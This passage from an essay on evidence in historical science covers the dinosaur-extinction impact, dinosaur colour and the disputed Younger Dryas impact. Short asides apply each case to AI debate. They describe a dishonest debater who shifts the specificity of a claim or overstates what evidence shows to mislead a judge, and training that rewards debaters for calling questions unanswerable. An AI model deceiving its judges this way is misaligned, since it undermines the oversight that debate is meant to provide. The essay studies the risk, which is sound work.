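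| No plutonium-244, and normal iridium isotopes | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | No bearing | Impact and eruptions |
| Shocked quartz worldwide | Expected | No known mechanism | Unexplained | Unexplained | Nothing |
| Crater of matching age and composition | Expected | Unexplained | Unexplained | Unexplained | Nothing |
| Ammonites just below the boundary and none above | Fits | Fits a short, violent phase | Fits | Fits disease but not a slow decline | All the sudden causes |
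| Pollen lost at the boundary, then many fern spores | Fits | Fits a short, violent phase | Fits | Does not fit well | Impact, eruptions, star |

The quartz and the crater show that there was an impact, but someone who accepts that can still believe that the eruptions killed most of the species.

### Whether the impact caused the extinction

Palaeontologists were slower to accept the impact as the cause of the extinction, with good reason. For the asteroid to be responsible, the extinction had to be sudden and worldwide. In the early 1980s, they could not tell from the fossil record whether the deaths occurred within a few years or were spread over 10,000 or even 500,000 years. Some fossils also suggested that the extinctions were well under way before the asteroid arrived. Cleland (2001) says in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* that the iridium and quartz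 became a smoking gun for the extinction only once it was clear that the dinosaurs had died out fairly quickly at about the time of the impact.

Peter Ward's work on ammonites helped change opinions. Ward searched sea cliffs on the Spanish side of the Bay of Biscay, where ammonites are plentiful and the boundary is well preserved. The closest ammonite he found was 10 metres below the boundary, and in 1983 he suspected that ammonites had died out tens of thousands of years before the impact. He then searched a short distance up the coast in France and found abundant ammonites within a metre of the boundary. Something had apparently driven them out of the Spanish site while they were still thriving nearby.

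Cleland observes that the French fossils were much better evidence that the ammonites had survived until the impact than the empty Spanish rock had been that they had not. She puts this down to the vagueness of predictions about the past, since a species missing from one cliff may turn up in another. A calculation based on one in Forber and Griffith makes the difference clearer. Suppose that geologists search a bed of rock just below the boundary for a particular species. Let a be the chance that they find a fossil there if the species was still alive. If the impact killed the species, it must have been alive. If it died out separately, it had only some chance, q, of still being alive. The likelihood ratios are then

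finding nothing: P(nothing | separate) / P(nothing | impact) = (1 − qa) / (1 − a)

finding a fossil: P(fossil | impact) / P(fossil | separate) = a / (qa) = 1 / q.

With a and q both at 0.1, finding a fossil favours the impact by a factor of 10, while finding nothing favours a separate extinction by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90). If the same search failed for ten rare species and the results were independent, the combined ratio would still be only about 2.6. The results might not be independent, since a single gap in the rock could account for all ten failures.

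Palaeontologists call the resulting pattern the Signor-Lipps effect, after Philip Signor and Jere Lipps, who described it in 1982. Rare species tend to leave their last known fossils well before they die out, so a sudden extinction can look gradual. The effect makes the impact hypothesis compatible with species that seem to disappear before the impact, but it also means those fossils give the hypothesis little support.

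Common organisms are more informative. If a is 0.9, as it might be for pollen, finding nothing gives a ratio of 0.91/0.10, or 9.1, so a real early decline would be easy to detect. Certain kinds of pollen last up to the top of the iridium-rich clay in western North America and then vanish. For a geologically brief time afterwards, fern spores are unusually common compared with the pollen of flowering plants. *Disruption of the terrestrial plant ecosystem at the Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary, western interior* (1984) reported this change at two widely separated sites and attributed it to a catastrophe that probably affected the whole continent. Ferns quickly colonise devastated ground, as they did after Mount St Helens erupted in 1980. In the sea, the shells of tiny floating organisms called foraminifera almost disappear within millimetres of the iridium.

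Forber and Griffith conclude from this evidence that the impact caused some of the extinctions. They think the stronger claim, that it caused nearly all of them, had much less support, and that the argument for it risks being circular. Defenders of the stronger claim use the impact to date the extinction of species with poor fossil records, then cite the sudden extinction of so many species as evidence that the impact was responsible.

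One could avoid the circle by predicting which species an impact would kill and then checking. Crocodilians and birds survived but non-avian dinosaurs did not, and foraminifera living on the sea floor were hardly affected. Supporters of the impact hypothesis have suggested that habitat, diet, body size or population size determined which species survived. But Forber and Griffith point out that these suggestions are loose enough to fit a revised list of survivors just as well.

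### The Deccan eruptions

The main alternative to the asteroid impact as the sole cause of the extinction is still volcanism in India, either alone or together with the impact. In 2010 a large international team reviewed twenty years of research and concluded that the impact remained the best explanation. Three groups of critics replied in the same journal. One argued for several causes and another for the volcanic hypothesis, while a group led by Gerta Keller accused the reviewers of overlooking evidence. Keller had earlier argued that the Chicxulub impact came before the mass extinction.

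Better dates have since narrowed the disagreement. In 2019 teams led by Blair Schoene and Courtney Sprain published detailed dates for the Deccan lavas, and both sets show that the main eruptions lasted roughly 700,000 to 800,000 years, beginning before the impact and continuing long after it. Schoene's team also identified a strong pulse that began tens of thousands of years before the extinction, but Sprain's dates were not precise enough to confirm it or rule it out.

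In 2024 Lauren O'Connor and colleagues published temperature estimates based on molecules in fossil peat from the western United States. They found that temperatures fell by about 5°C some 30,000 years before the boundary, which they attributed to sulphur from the eruptions, and recovered before the extinction. If other regions followed the same pattern, the eruptions changed the climate severely without causing a mass extinction at the time, so they are unlikely to have been the main cause of the later one. They may still have left some species more vulnerable to the impact.

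The length of the eruptions also weakens the volcanic case, because it would not be very surprising if an extinction with a different cause happened during them. An asteroid unrelated to the extinction would have had to strike at nearly the same time by chance.

### A capstone or a convergence

Cleland broadly agrees with Forber and Griffith about how the evidence accumulated, but they disagree about what made it strong. On Cleland's account, the iridium narrowed the serious hypotheses to impact and volcanism, and the quartz then settled the choice in favor of impact. She counts the iridium and the quartz together as the smoking gun.

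Forber and Griffith object that no trace supports a hypothesis by itself. A geologist who infers an impact from shocked quartz also assumes that volcanoes can't produce it and that the grains didn't come from elsewhere. A critic can always attack the weakest of these assumptions. Forber and Griffith therefore think the case is strong mainly because of convergence, meaning that different traces lead to the same conclusion through different assumptions.

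One doubtful assumption can greatly weaken the evidence from a trace. Suppose a geologist sees a 10% chance that volcanoes can shock quartz, and thinks that if they can, shocked quartz is as likely after an eruption as after an impact. If they can't, an eruption would never leave any. Shocked quartz is then a tenth as likely on the volcanic hypothesis as on the impact hypothesis, so its likelihood ratio is 10, however perfect the grains are. A second trace with an independent 10% doubt would bring the ratio to 100. But if the second trace depends on the same assumption as the first, the ratio stays at 10, because an error in that assumption would undermine both.

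Forber and Griffith's main example is the size of the asteroid, which Alvarez and colleagues had estimated in four ways. In one, they calculated how much iridium had fallen on the whole Earth and how large an asteroid would be needed to supply it. If all the Earth had received as much as the Danish site, the total would be about 370,000 tonnes. Ordinary stony meteorites contain roughly half a gram of iridium per tonne. Alvarez and colleagues also assumed, based on the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, that only 22% of the material had stayed in the stratosphere long enough to spread around the world. These figures give an asteroid about 14 kilometres across. Sites with less iridium gave diameters as low as 6.6 kilometres.

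A second method used the thickness of the clay, assuming it was dust from the impact, and gave a diameter of 7.5 kilometres. The other two methods, which were rougher, used the known frequency of impacts and the amount of dust needed to darken the sky. All four estimates fell between 6 and 14 kilometres. The crater later gave a fifth estimate that did not depend on the iridium or the clay. A crater is about twenty times as wide as the object that makes it, so a 180-kilometre crater implies an asteroid about 9 kilometres wide.

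The agreement is good evidence for a single impact, but it is less precise than it looks. An asteroid's diameter depends on the cube root of its mass, so a large error in the mass changes the diameter only modestly. An asteroid 14 kilometres wide has nearly thirteen times the mass of one 6 kilometres wide. The iridium and clay methods also share the 22% figure, although Forber and Griffith note that changing it would move both estimates together. I put more weight on the crater's age and composition, which could easily have failed to match the boundary layer.

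The iridium layer shows how convergence can fail. When geologists measured it at dozens of sites, they ruled out local accidents, because water seeping through the rock in Denmark would not affect a bed in New Zealand. The extra sites did much less to rule out causes that act everywhere at once, such as an exploding star or a change in the chemistry of the sea. The absence of plutonium-244 and the measurement of seawater were stronger evidence against those causes than another dozen iridium readings would have been.

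Cleland returned to the subject in 2013, calling a smoking gun a "capstone" on the rest of the evidence and writing that few traces would clearly favour a hypothesis if considered alone. She was answering a different critic, Maarten Kleinhans, but her point also answers much of Forber and Griffith's objection. She allows that a smoking gun may be a large and varied body of evidence, such as the studies of ammonites, foraminifera and pollen that persuaded most palaeontologists.

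Forber and Griffith had already considered the idea that several traces could together make up a smoking gun. They think it leaves out how the traces support one another, and that which trace gets called the smoking gun depends largely on the history of discovery. Suppose a geologist will accept the impact hypothesis once the odds reach 50 to 1. The odds start even, and the quartz and the crater each multiply them by 10. Whichever is found second takes the odds past 50 to 1 and looks decisive, but the final odds are 100 to 1 in either order.

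I think Forber and Griffith better explain why the conclusion is secure, and that Cleland better explains how to search. Additional traces are useful only if they help decide between the hypotheses people are still considering. By 1983, a geologist who wanted to decide between impact and eruptions had more to gain from looking for something eruptions could not make than from finding iridium at a forty-first site. Researchers later looked for some of the same materials as evidence of a much more recent impact, at the start of the Younger Dryas cold period.

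### Good evidence and slow judges

Most geologists accepted the impact within about eight years of the 1980 paper. Palaeontologists took longer to accept it as the cause of the extinction, and some still don't accept it as the only cause. Most geologists accepted Wegener's hypothesis of continental drift only after about half a century, once they had both evidence from magnetic stripes on the sea floor and a mechanism for the movement.

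Cleland concludes from this that a successful hypothesis needs a believable cause and must also unify many traces. The delay was at least partly reasonable. If geologists thought the odds were 1,000 to 1 against continents moving sideways, because they knew of nothing that could move them, then even traces with a combined likelihood ratio of 50 would leave the odds at 20 to 1 against. Once there was a mechanism, the starting odds improved, and the same coastlines and fossils became much more persuasive without being measured again.

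This is a problem for AI debate because a judge normally gives a verdict soon after reading the arguments. If two debaters had argued about continental drift before a panel of geologists in 1930, the honest debater would probably have lost, even with an accurate account of all the traces then known. A developer who trained on that verdict would have rewarded the debater who said the continents had never moved.

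## Dinosaur colour, once thought unknowable

Palaeontologists seemed to have no traces of dinosaur colour to argue about, whereas the geologists who rejected continental drift could at least see the matching coastlines. In 2005 Derek Turner used dinosaur colour as an example of local underdetermination, a tie between rival hypotheses that will probably never be broken. One artist might paint a dinosaur grey and another paint it with stripes, and no known fossil favoured either picture. Within five years, two teams of palaeontologists had published evidence for the colours of dinosaur feathers.

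### Why the prediction was reasonable

Turner based his view on how fossils form as well as on a lack of finds. Skin and feathers usually rot before they fossilise, and palaeontologists assumed that any information about colour was lost with them. In *Making Prehistory*, he compared fossilisation to a criminal removing clues from a crime scene. If he was right, digging up more dinosaurs would not help, because fossilisation would have removed the evidence of colour from all of them.

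Palaeontologists had known about fossil feathers since 1861, when *Archaeopteryx*, an early relative of birds, was discovered. From the 1990s they also found many feathered dinosaurs in north-eastern China. But Turner says nobody thought to look for the remains of pigment in these fossils until Jakob Vinther did, as a graduate student working on squid ink.

Under a microscope, tightly packed, rounded bodies, each about a thousandth of a millimetre long, often mark the outline of a fossil feather. These bodies are evidence of colour, but in 1983 a researcher working on German fossils interpreted them as bacteria that had coated the feather as it decayed. Bacteria would presumably grow on a red feather as readily as on a black one, so under this interpretation the bodies revealed nothing about colour.

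### Reading pigment from shape

Vinther proposed that they were melanosomes, the tiny packets in which animals store the pigment melanin. One common form of melanin, eumelanin, makes feathers black or grey, and the other, phaeomelanin, makes them yellowish to reddish brown. In living birds, melanosomes containing eumelanin tend to be long and rod-shaped, while those containing phaeomelanin are rounder. The shape of a fossil melanosome can therefore be evidence of colour even if the pigment has changed.

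In 2008 Vinther and colleagues examined a fossil feather with dark and light bands and found microscopic bodies only in the dark ones. This pattern is expected of melanosomes, which contain pigment, whereas bacteria would probably have spread over the whole feather.

Zhang, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Fossilized melanosomes and the colour of Cretaceous dinosaurs and birds*, applied the idea to Chinese fossils between 120 and 131 million years old. They examined more than 200 samples from one specimen of an early bird, *Confuciusornis*, and found melanosomes in almost all of them. Feathered dinosaurs were too rare to damage this much, so they removed only one large flake from *Sinosauropteryx*, a small predator covered in simple filaments. The flake came from near the base of the tail. They picked small samples of filament off the back of it with a scalpel and examined them under an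 electron microscope.

Across all their fossils, they found bodies of two shapes. The long ones measured about 800–1,000 nanometres by 200–400, and most of the rounder ones measured 500–700 by 300–600. A few of the rounder bodies were up to 900 nanometres long, so the two groups overlap slightly and a single body could be hard to classify. For comparison, they plucked feathers from a museum specimen of a male zebra finch, whose breast feathers contain mostly eumelanin and whose flank feathers are rich in phaeomelanin. The fossil bodies were well within the size range for living birds.

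Zhang and colleagues found only the rounder kind of melanosome in the *Sinosauropteryx* filaments. They concluded that the stripes on the tail, and possibly the crest along the back, were chestnut to reddish brown.

They also had to rule out bacteria and mineral grains, which can have similar shapes. The bodies lay inside the remains of the feathers and filaments, whereas a film of bacteria would have coated the surface. The bodies were also mainly carbon, and less than a tenth the size of the round clusters of iron pyrite found with these fossils. The melanosomes also helped with a dispute over the filaments of *Sinosauropteryx*, which some researchers had argued were shredded collagen from under the skin. Collagen fibres would not have melanosomes embedded in them, so the filaments had probably grown from the skin's outer layer, as feathers do.

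The evidence for melanosomes was much stronger than the evidence for a colour pattern. When Zimmer (2010) reported the study, Vinther told him that "one or two samples is not going to do it." Vinther belonged to the other team, which soon published a fuller reconstruction of *Anchiornis*, a feathered dinosaur from the Jurassic. The team compared the shape and density of its melanosomes with those in living birds, and inferred a grey and dark body, a reddish-brown crown, and white limb feathers with black tips.

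### Shrunken melanosomes and missing pigments

A single feather attributed to *Archaeopteryx* shows that the method can easily give the wrong answer. In 2012 one team inferred from its melanosomes that it had been black. The next year another team used X-rays to map chemical traces of eumelanin across the whole feather and concluded that it had been pale with black edges and a black tip. They pointed out that melanosomes show the colour only at the point sampled.

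*Evidence corroborates identity of isolated fossil feather as a wing covert* reanalysed the melanosomes using a larger comparison set of living birds. It used quadratic discriminant analysis, which estimates how melanosome measurements vary within each colour from feathers of known colour. The method then applies Bayes' rule to the fossil's measurements to give a probability for each colour.

Some of the fossil melanosomes had survived as solid bodies, and others only as imprints in the limestone. The 86 imprints gave a 90% probability of matt black and no chance of an iridescent sheen. But the 22 solid melanosomes, analysed alone, gave a 79% probability of iridescence. The solid ones had probably shrunk, which made them resemble the narrower melanosomes of iridescent feathers, while the imprints had kept their original size. In an earlier experiment, McNamara and colleagues put modern feathers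 under high heat and pressure to imitate fossilisation, and the melanosomes shrank. Without the imprints, a researcher might reasonably have concluded that the feather was glossy.

Melanosome shape can mislead even without shrinkage. *Chemical characterization of pterosaur melanin challenges color inferences in extinct animals* reports a chemical analysis that found eumelanin in the head crest of *Tupandactylus*, a flying reptile. But the crest's melanosomes looked just like those that hold phaeomelanin in living animals, so anyone relying on shape could have inferred the wrong pigment.

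*Taphonomic experiments reveal authentic molecular signals for fossil melanins* gives an accuracy of only 61.9% for colour reconstructions based on shape alone. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of colours in the test. With two colours, equally common and equally easy to mistake for each other, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.6 (0.619/0.381). With four, and the errors spread evenly, the result would favour the chosen colour over any particular rival by about 5 to 1. The same work confirmed that phaeomelanin can survive in fossils, so researchers can sometimes test for the pigment directly.

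Melanosome shape is also a more reliable guide to colour in some animals than in others. In 2014 a group that had earlier worked on *Anchiornis* suggested that melanosomes vary enough in shape to indicate colour only in mammal hair and in feathers with a central shaft and side branches. *Sinosauropteryx*, the subject of the first famous result, had only simple filaments. If the suggestion is right, the reddish-brown colour inferred for its tail is less certain than the colours inferred for *Anchiornis*.

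Animals also have melanosomes in their internal organs, and *Non-integumentary melanosomes can bias reconstructions of the colours of fossil vertebrates* warns that these may end up within the outline of a fossil and be mistaken for evidence of skin colour. Pigments other than melanin leave no melanosomes. A canary's yellow, for example, comes from carotenoids, so a dinosaur with a similar pigment might look pale or brown in a reconstruction based on melanin. Johan Lindgren, who studies fossil pigments, told EARTH Magazine that "true dinosaur coloration may be lost to time", although he would not rule out a complete picture.

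Palaeontologists still disagree about how far to trust the method. The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years* reports that some reject any inference about an extinct animal's appearance from the shape of its melanosomes alone. Others have extended the method. In 2025, *Iridescent structural coloration in a crested Cretaceous enantiornithine bird* used the arrangement of melanosomes in a fossil crest to model how the feathers would have reflected light. The estimated colours ranged from red to deep blue, which rules out a plain black crest but leaves the exact colour uncertain.

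The 2010 result may also be about a different dinosaur. In 2025 Rui Qiu and colleagues named two new species from north-eastern China (summarised in Novataxa 2025), a second species of *Sinosauropteryx* and *Huadanosaurus sinensis*, which Sankaran (2025) describes as a hunter of mammals with strong jaws. According to *Dinosaur coloration*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the reference specimen for *Huadanosaurus* is the fossil that Zhang and colleagues sampled. They had described it as a new specimen that nobody had yet studied in detail. If the wiki is correct, the finding of reddish-brown filaments still stands, but it is evidence about *Huadanosaurus* rather than *Sinosauropteryx*.

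### Settled at one level of detail, tied at the next

Turner accepts that he lost his bet. He still thinks dinosaur colour was a real case of local underdetermination in 2005, because his definition required only that current theory give "some reason" to expect the tie to last. The tie ended when the theory changed. He thinks his error was to treat a few such ties as grounds for general pessimism about what we can learn about the past. By the same reasoning, one surprising success doesn't justify general optimism.

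His main argument for this is that an answered question usually leads to more detailed ones. If we know the colour of an adult *Sinosauropteryx*, we can ask what colour its hatchlings were, for which there may be no suitable fossils. Michael Benton, one of Zhang's co-authors, said in National Geographic's *What colours were dinosaur feathers?* that a striped tail suggested some kind of display, but he couldn't say whether the display was a warning or part of a contest for mates.

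We also don't know how dinosaurs looked to one another. Human eyes have three kinds of colour-detecting cell, while birds have four and can see some ultraviolet light. Dinosaurs probably had four as well, since birds and living reptiles do. A reconstruction in colours humans can see might therefore leave out part of what mattered to the animals.

Whether the evidence settles a question therefore depends on how detailed the question is. Suppose the melanosomes make it 90% probable that a tail was reddish brown, but would be equally likely in a chestnut tail or a brighter rust one. If those are the only two shades of reddish brown, and they were equally probable to begin with, each has a probability of 45%. The evidence supports the broad claim well without favouring either shade. Better evidence may favour one, but a detailed claim can never be more probable than a broader claim that it implies.

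This matters in a debate because either side can change how specific the disputed claim is. A dishonest debater who denies that the tail was reddish brown might demand the exact shade, then treat the lack of an answer as a failure of the whole case. A debater might also prove that the animal had melanosomes, then describe its colour pattern as though the same evidence had established it. In both cases the judge needs to keep to the original question and check which claim each trace supports.

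### Inferring one past fact from another

Some facts about the past left no readable trace, but they may still be connected to facts that did leave one. In *Hot-Blooded Gluttons*, the philosopher Adrian Currie (2016) argues that historical scientists often rely on these connections. His main example concerns the sauropods, long-necked, plant-eating dinosaurs that weighed between 15 and 50 tonnes.

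Sauropods started life at about 5 kilograms and could grow to 10,000 times that weight in around twenty years. Their bone structure also indicates rapid growth. Cold-blooded animals grow much more slowly, so there is good reason to think sauropods were warm-blooded, at least while young. But warm-blooded animals need far more food. A five-tonne elephant feeds for sixteen hours a day, and a sauropod ten times as heavy could not have fed for ten times as long.

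No fossil shows how much a sauropod ate in a day. But if it was warm-blooded, it must have taken in food very efficiently, and the biologists Martin Sander and Marcus Clauss explained how its anatomy could have allowed this. Sauropods did not chew, so they could swallow plants quickly. They also lacked the large, complicated teeth of a mammal, so their heads could be small, which made very long necks practical. A long neck let the animal reach a lot of food without moving its body. Digesting unchewed plants requires a large gut, and a sauropod's huge body had room for one.

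Currie says that the two hypotheses support each other. Suppose that warm and cold blood are equally likely at first, and that a warm-blooded sauropod must have been an efficient eater, while a cold-blooded one had a 40% chance of being one. If the necks and teeth show that sauropods ate efficiently, the odds of warm blood rise by a factor of 2.5 (1/0.4), and its probability goes from 50% to 71%. The inference also works in the other direction. If we know nothing about feeding, but the bones raise the probability of warm blood to 90%, the probability of efficient eating goes from 70% to 94%.

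The judge has to count each piece of evidence only once. The bones make efficient eating more probable, but the judge can't then count that higher probability as new evidence of warm blood. Two claims that depended only on each other would have no support, however well they fitted together. Cleland objected that coherent stories about the past are often too speculative to count as evidence. Currie answers that well-tested theories must connect the facts, as the physiology of living animals connects body heat to food. He acknowledges that the case for warm-blooded sauropods isn't conclusive, partly because such large animals might have overheated.

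Inferences from colour to behaviour are weaker. Some dinosaurs seem to have been dark above and pale below, a pattern that can camouflage living animals. *Melanins in Fossil Animals* (Negro, Finlayson and Galván, 2018) notes that the pattern could also have helped with communication or protected the skin from ultraviolet light. Making melanin also takes resources, so an animal may produce less of it where it is not needed. A pale belly is therefore only modest evidence that a dinosaur relied on camouflage.

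### When a debater says that nothing could settle the question

Suppose two AI systems had debated in 2005 whether a particular dinosaur had a reddish-brown tail. Neither could have pointed to a trace that favoured its answer, so a judge forced to choose would have been guessing. A debater could correctly have said that the available evidence did not settle the question. But to say that no evidence could ever settle it would have been a further claim about the world, and probably a false one.

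Turner separates these two claims in his own prediction. It was reasonable to bet that nobody would discover the colours of the dinosaurs with the methods of 2005, and that bet would have won, but betting against every future method was much riskier. He does not rule out the second kind of bet, because some look safe. For example, we will probably never know exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid struck, because only a tiny fraction of the animals in any species become fossils.

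A judge can therefore ask what destroyed the traces and how anyone knows that none survived. These questions have a good answer for the number of tyrannosaurs, but in 2005 the answer for dinosaur colour relied on an assumption about feathers that nobody had checked by looking for melanosomes.

Turner also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If scientists agree that a question is hopeless, they stop developing methods that might answer it, so it stays unanswered. Something similar could happen in AI debate if judges readily accept that a question is unanswerable. Training would then reward debaters for saying so, and they would have less reason to search for a trace that others have missed.

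New methods can also change which side the evidence favours. If two debaters had argued about the pterosaur's crest with only microscope images, the one who said it contained phaeomelanin would have had the better case, but the chemical test would have reversed that. In his later work, Currie says historical scientists break some ties by returning to data that earlier researchers collected with different technology. Developers could similarly keep debate transcripts and judge them again when a better test becomes available.

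## The Younger Dryas impact hypothesis and its disputed traces

A determined search for traces can also turn up misleading ones. Since 2007, a group of researchers has argued that a comet or asteroid caused an abrupt change in climate about 12,800 years ago and left a layer of debris similar to the one at the end of the Cretaceous. They have reported about a dozen kinds of trace from more than 50 sites, but most specialists are unconvinced.

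As the last ice age was ending, the lands around the North Atlantic suddenly turned cold again and stayed cold for more than a thousand years, a period geologists call the Younger Dryas. The usual explanation is that meltwater from the shrinking North American ice sheet weakened the ocean currents that carry heat north. But Green, Baldini and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A possible volcanic origin for the Greenland ice core Pt anomaly* that after decades of research nobody is sure where the meltwater came from or which way it flowed.

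Firestone, West and colleagues (2007), in *Evidence for an extraterrestrial impact 12,900 years ago*, proposed that an impact contributed to the cooling, the extinction of mammoths and other large animals, and the end of the Clovis culture, one of the earliest known in North America. In the version that Boslough (2012) summarises, one or more objects exploded over the ice sheet, and the shock wave destabilised it. Firestone and colleagues drew on a black, carbon-rich layer found at about 50 sites. They reported that Clovis tools and bones of the extinct animals lie below this layer but not within or above it.

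The original list of traces included magnetic grains containing iridium, tiny magnetic beads called spherules, charcoal, soot, beads of carbon, and glass-like carbon containing nanodiamonds, which are diamonds a few millionths of a millimetre across. It also included hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes with helium from space inside them. By 2020, when proponents published *Evidence of Cosmic Impact at Abu Hureyra, Syria*, they had added melted glass, platinum, nickel and cobalt, and they later added shocked quartz. If one impact made all of these, the convergence would be at least as impressive as the one at the end of the Cretaceous.

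### Spherules and a blind test

Todd Surovell and his colleagues looked for magnetic grains and spherules at seven sites of about the right age, including two from the original study. In *An independent evaluation of the Younger Dryas extraterrestrial impact hypothesis* (2009), they reported that they could not reproduce any of the original results. In *Independent evaluation of conflicting microspherule results from different investigations* (2012), LeCompte, Goodyear and colleagues criticised Surovell's team for not following the proper methods. Surovell answered that the proponents had changed their methods afterwards and then blamed him for not using the new ones.

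A better test had already begun in 2007, when James and Douglas Kennett, who had co-written the original proposal, met Vance Holliday, who became one of its main critics, at Lubbock Lake, an archaeological site in Texas. They agreed to split a set of samples, labelled with random numbers, and send one half to James Kennett's laboratory and the other to Surovell's. The six samples came from below, at and above the start of the Younger Dryas. *A Blind Test of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis* (Holliday, Surovell and Johnson, 2016) reports the outcome.

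The two laboratories found similar amounts of magnetic material overall, and both found few or no spherules in five of the six samples. In the sixth, Surovell's laboratory again found very few, but Kennett's found 100 to 10,000 times as many as in the other samples, along with far more nanodiamonds. That sample came from the top of the section, in mud at least 1,300 years younger than the proposed impact. Walter Alvarez, of the iridium team, acted as intermediary and compared Kennett's results with the ages of the layers in 2010. Kennett never published the results, but they became public because the researchers had worked under a state permit.

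Suppose an impact would have given an 80% chance of a peak in the boundary sample, and that without an impact a peak was equally likely in any of the six samples. A peak in one of the other five then has a probability of 20% with an impact and 83% without one, which favours no impact by about 4 to 1. A peak in the boundary sample would have favoured an impact by nearly 5 to 1, so the result could have counted against either side.

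This was only one site, and its dates came from matching the layers to dated sections 15 to 75 metres away. Proponents also objected that the samples were too thick, although at 2 to 9 centimetres they were thinner than many of the proponents' own.

The two laboratories may have disagreed because they counted different kinds of grains as spherules. In 2007 Allen West, another author of the original proposal, wrote a guide with photographs of typical spherules. His 2010 version included rough and teardrop-shaped grains. Holliday and colleagues photographed grains from one Lubbock Lake sample and found that hardly any would count as spherules under the 2007 guide, but almost all would under the 2010 version.

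Genuine spherules can also come from volcanoes and the ordinary fall of meteoritic dust. Proponents accept that some of the spherules and nanodiamonds have a terrestrial origin, but researchers disagree about how to tell which. Hagstrum, Firestone and colleagues (2017), in *Impact-related microspherules in Late Pleistocene Alaskan and Yukon “muck” deposits*, found spherules in seven of nine mammoth and bison skulls and inferred repeated catastrophes. If they are right, a layer of spherules is evidence of an impact at some time, and only good dates can connect it to the Younger Dryas.

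Those dates vary in quality. Proponents combined 354 dates from 23 sections in 12 countries and concluded that the layer formed between 12,835 and 12,735 years ago. But they also counted nine sites with poor dates or none, partly because a layer there contained the expected markers. This is circular if the markers are supposed to show that the layer has the same age everywhere. At another site, Barber Creek, charcoal from below the claimed impact layer is only about 12,480 years old. The proponents' estimate for the layer has a margin of 535 years either way, which includes dates younger than the charcoal.

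### Platinum in the Greenland ice

In 2013, a Harvard team led by Michail Petaev reported the first important platinum result, a peak of about 80 parts per trillion in a Greenland ice core, near the start of the Younger Dryas. The average over the ice they measured was less than 4 parts per trillion. They suggested that the source might have been an unusual iron meteorite, rich in platinum and poor in iridium.

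In *Widespread platinum anomaly documented at the Younger Dryas onset*, Christopher Moore and colleagues then reported raised platinum at 11 sites in six American states. Platinum averaged 6 parts per billion in the boundary layer and 0.3 above and below it. *Sediment Cores from White Pond, South Carolina, contain a Platinum Anomaly* describes one of the better-dated peaks, from a lake core. The peak lies within 2 centimetres of sediment dated to 12,785 ± 58 years ago and coincides with a peak in soot.

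Other geochemists had already looked for platinum and related metals at sites in North America and Belgium. *Absence of geochemical evidence for an impact event* (2009) concluded that none of these sites had the enrichment expected from a large stony meteorite. Proponents pointed out that the data included small platinum peaks at two of the sites. The test might also have missed an iridium-poor iron meteorite, but such a meteorite would not easily explain the iridium that Firestone and colleagues had reported.

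Volcanoes can supply platinum too. Snow and ice contain platinum peaks from several twentieth-century eruptions, including Hekla's in Iceland in 1991. Green and colleagues tested whether the ancient peak came from Laacher See, a German volcano that erupted at about the right time, but found too little platinum in its ash. They now favour an unknown eruption in Iceland, partly because the platinum stayed high for about 14 years, a long time for a single explosion. Since neither the volcano nor a meteorite has been identified, it is not obvious that the volcanic explanation is better.

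The timing is a more serious problem for the impact hypothesis. In the chronology Green and colleagues used, the cooling began about 45 years before the platinum arrived, and three other recent studies found the same order. If that order is right, whatever brought the platinum could not have started the cooling. Nana Yobo, Brandon and colleagues (2026), in *Volcanic forcing of global climate cooling at the Younger Dryas onset*, instead cite cave records that put the platinum about 50 years before the cooling. They also treat the gap as evidence against a connection, but on their order of events an impact with a delayed effect would still be possible. The sediment dates can't settle which came first, since even at White Pond the margin of error is longer than the gap.

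Nana Yobo and colleagues studied osmium, a related metal, at a Florida site with more than 250 radiocarbon dates. The ratio of two osmium isotopes drops at the start of the Younger Dryas. Either a meteorite or a volcano could cause this drop, but the accompanying metals match volcanic gas. The ratio drops further in one older sample, so the osmium signal is not unique to the boundary either. Several eruptions might account for both drops, and ice cores record four large ones in roughly the century before the cooling.

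In May 2026, Moore, West and colleagues published a *Correction* to their 2017 platinum paper. They had called an extraterrestrial impact "the most plausible source" of the platinum, but now call an extraterrestrial contribution "one possible explanation" and state that their study does not identify the source. They did not withdraw their measurements from the 11 sites.

### Shocked quartz and two retractions

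Shocked quartz could have been much stronger evidence, as it was at the end of the Cretaceous. In September 2025, James Kennett and colleagues reported in *PLOS One* that they had found it at three Clovis sites, in Arizona, New Mexico and California. The journal retracted the paper in February 2026. The editors explained in *Retraction* (2026) that the team had left out some of the available radiocarbon dates, and that the dates they used ranged from centuries before the start of the Younger Dryas to centuries after it. The team had also sampled only part of each section, so nobody could tell whether the boundary layer contained more shocked quartz than the layers above and below.

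The editors and their advisers reviewed the article but did not report re-examining the grains, so the retraction does not show that the quartz is unshocked. But shocked grains can wash out of an older crater and settle in younger sediment, so a few of them at the boundary are good evidence of an impact when that layer formed only if they are much rarer elsewhere in the section.

On the same day, the journal retracted a paper by many of the same authors on cores from Baffin Bay, west of Greenland. Kennett had described the cores as the first sea-floor evidence of the impact. The editors wrote in their second notice, also titled *Retraction* (2026), that some of the supposed spherule fragments were foraminifera shells. Recalibrating the radiocarbon dates by the recommended method gave ages outside the Younger Dryas. One core had a peak outside the boundary layer as large as the peak inside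 the boundary layer in another core.

Eight of each paper's authors objected to its retraction. Moore told Retraction Watch (*Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions*) that "the core issue is procedural" and that he would have preferred to make corrections. His view may be fair for some complaints, such as the faulty references in the Baffin Bay paper. It is less convincing for the missing samples, because without them no one can estimate how probable the quartz would be if there had been no impact.

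### The long review and the replies

Before these papers appeared, Holliday, Daulton and colleagues (2023) had tried to end the argument with *Comprehensive refutation of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis (YDIH)*, a review of the evidence that runs to about 96,000 words. Petaev, whose team had found the Greenland platinum, was one of Holliday's twelve co-authors. The group concluded that much of the evidence was irreproducible or depended on flawed methods, and that the proponents had never settled on one consistent account of what happened.

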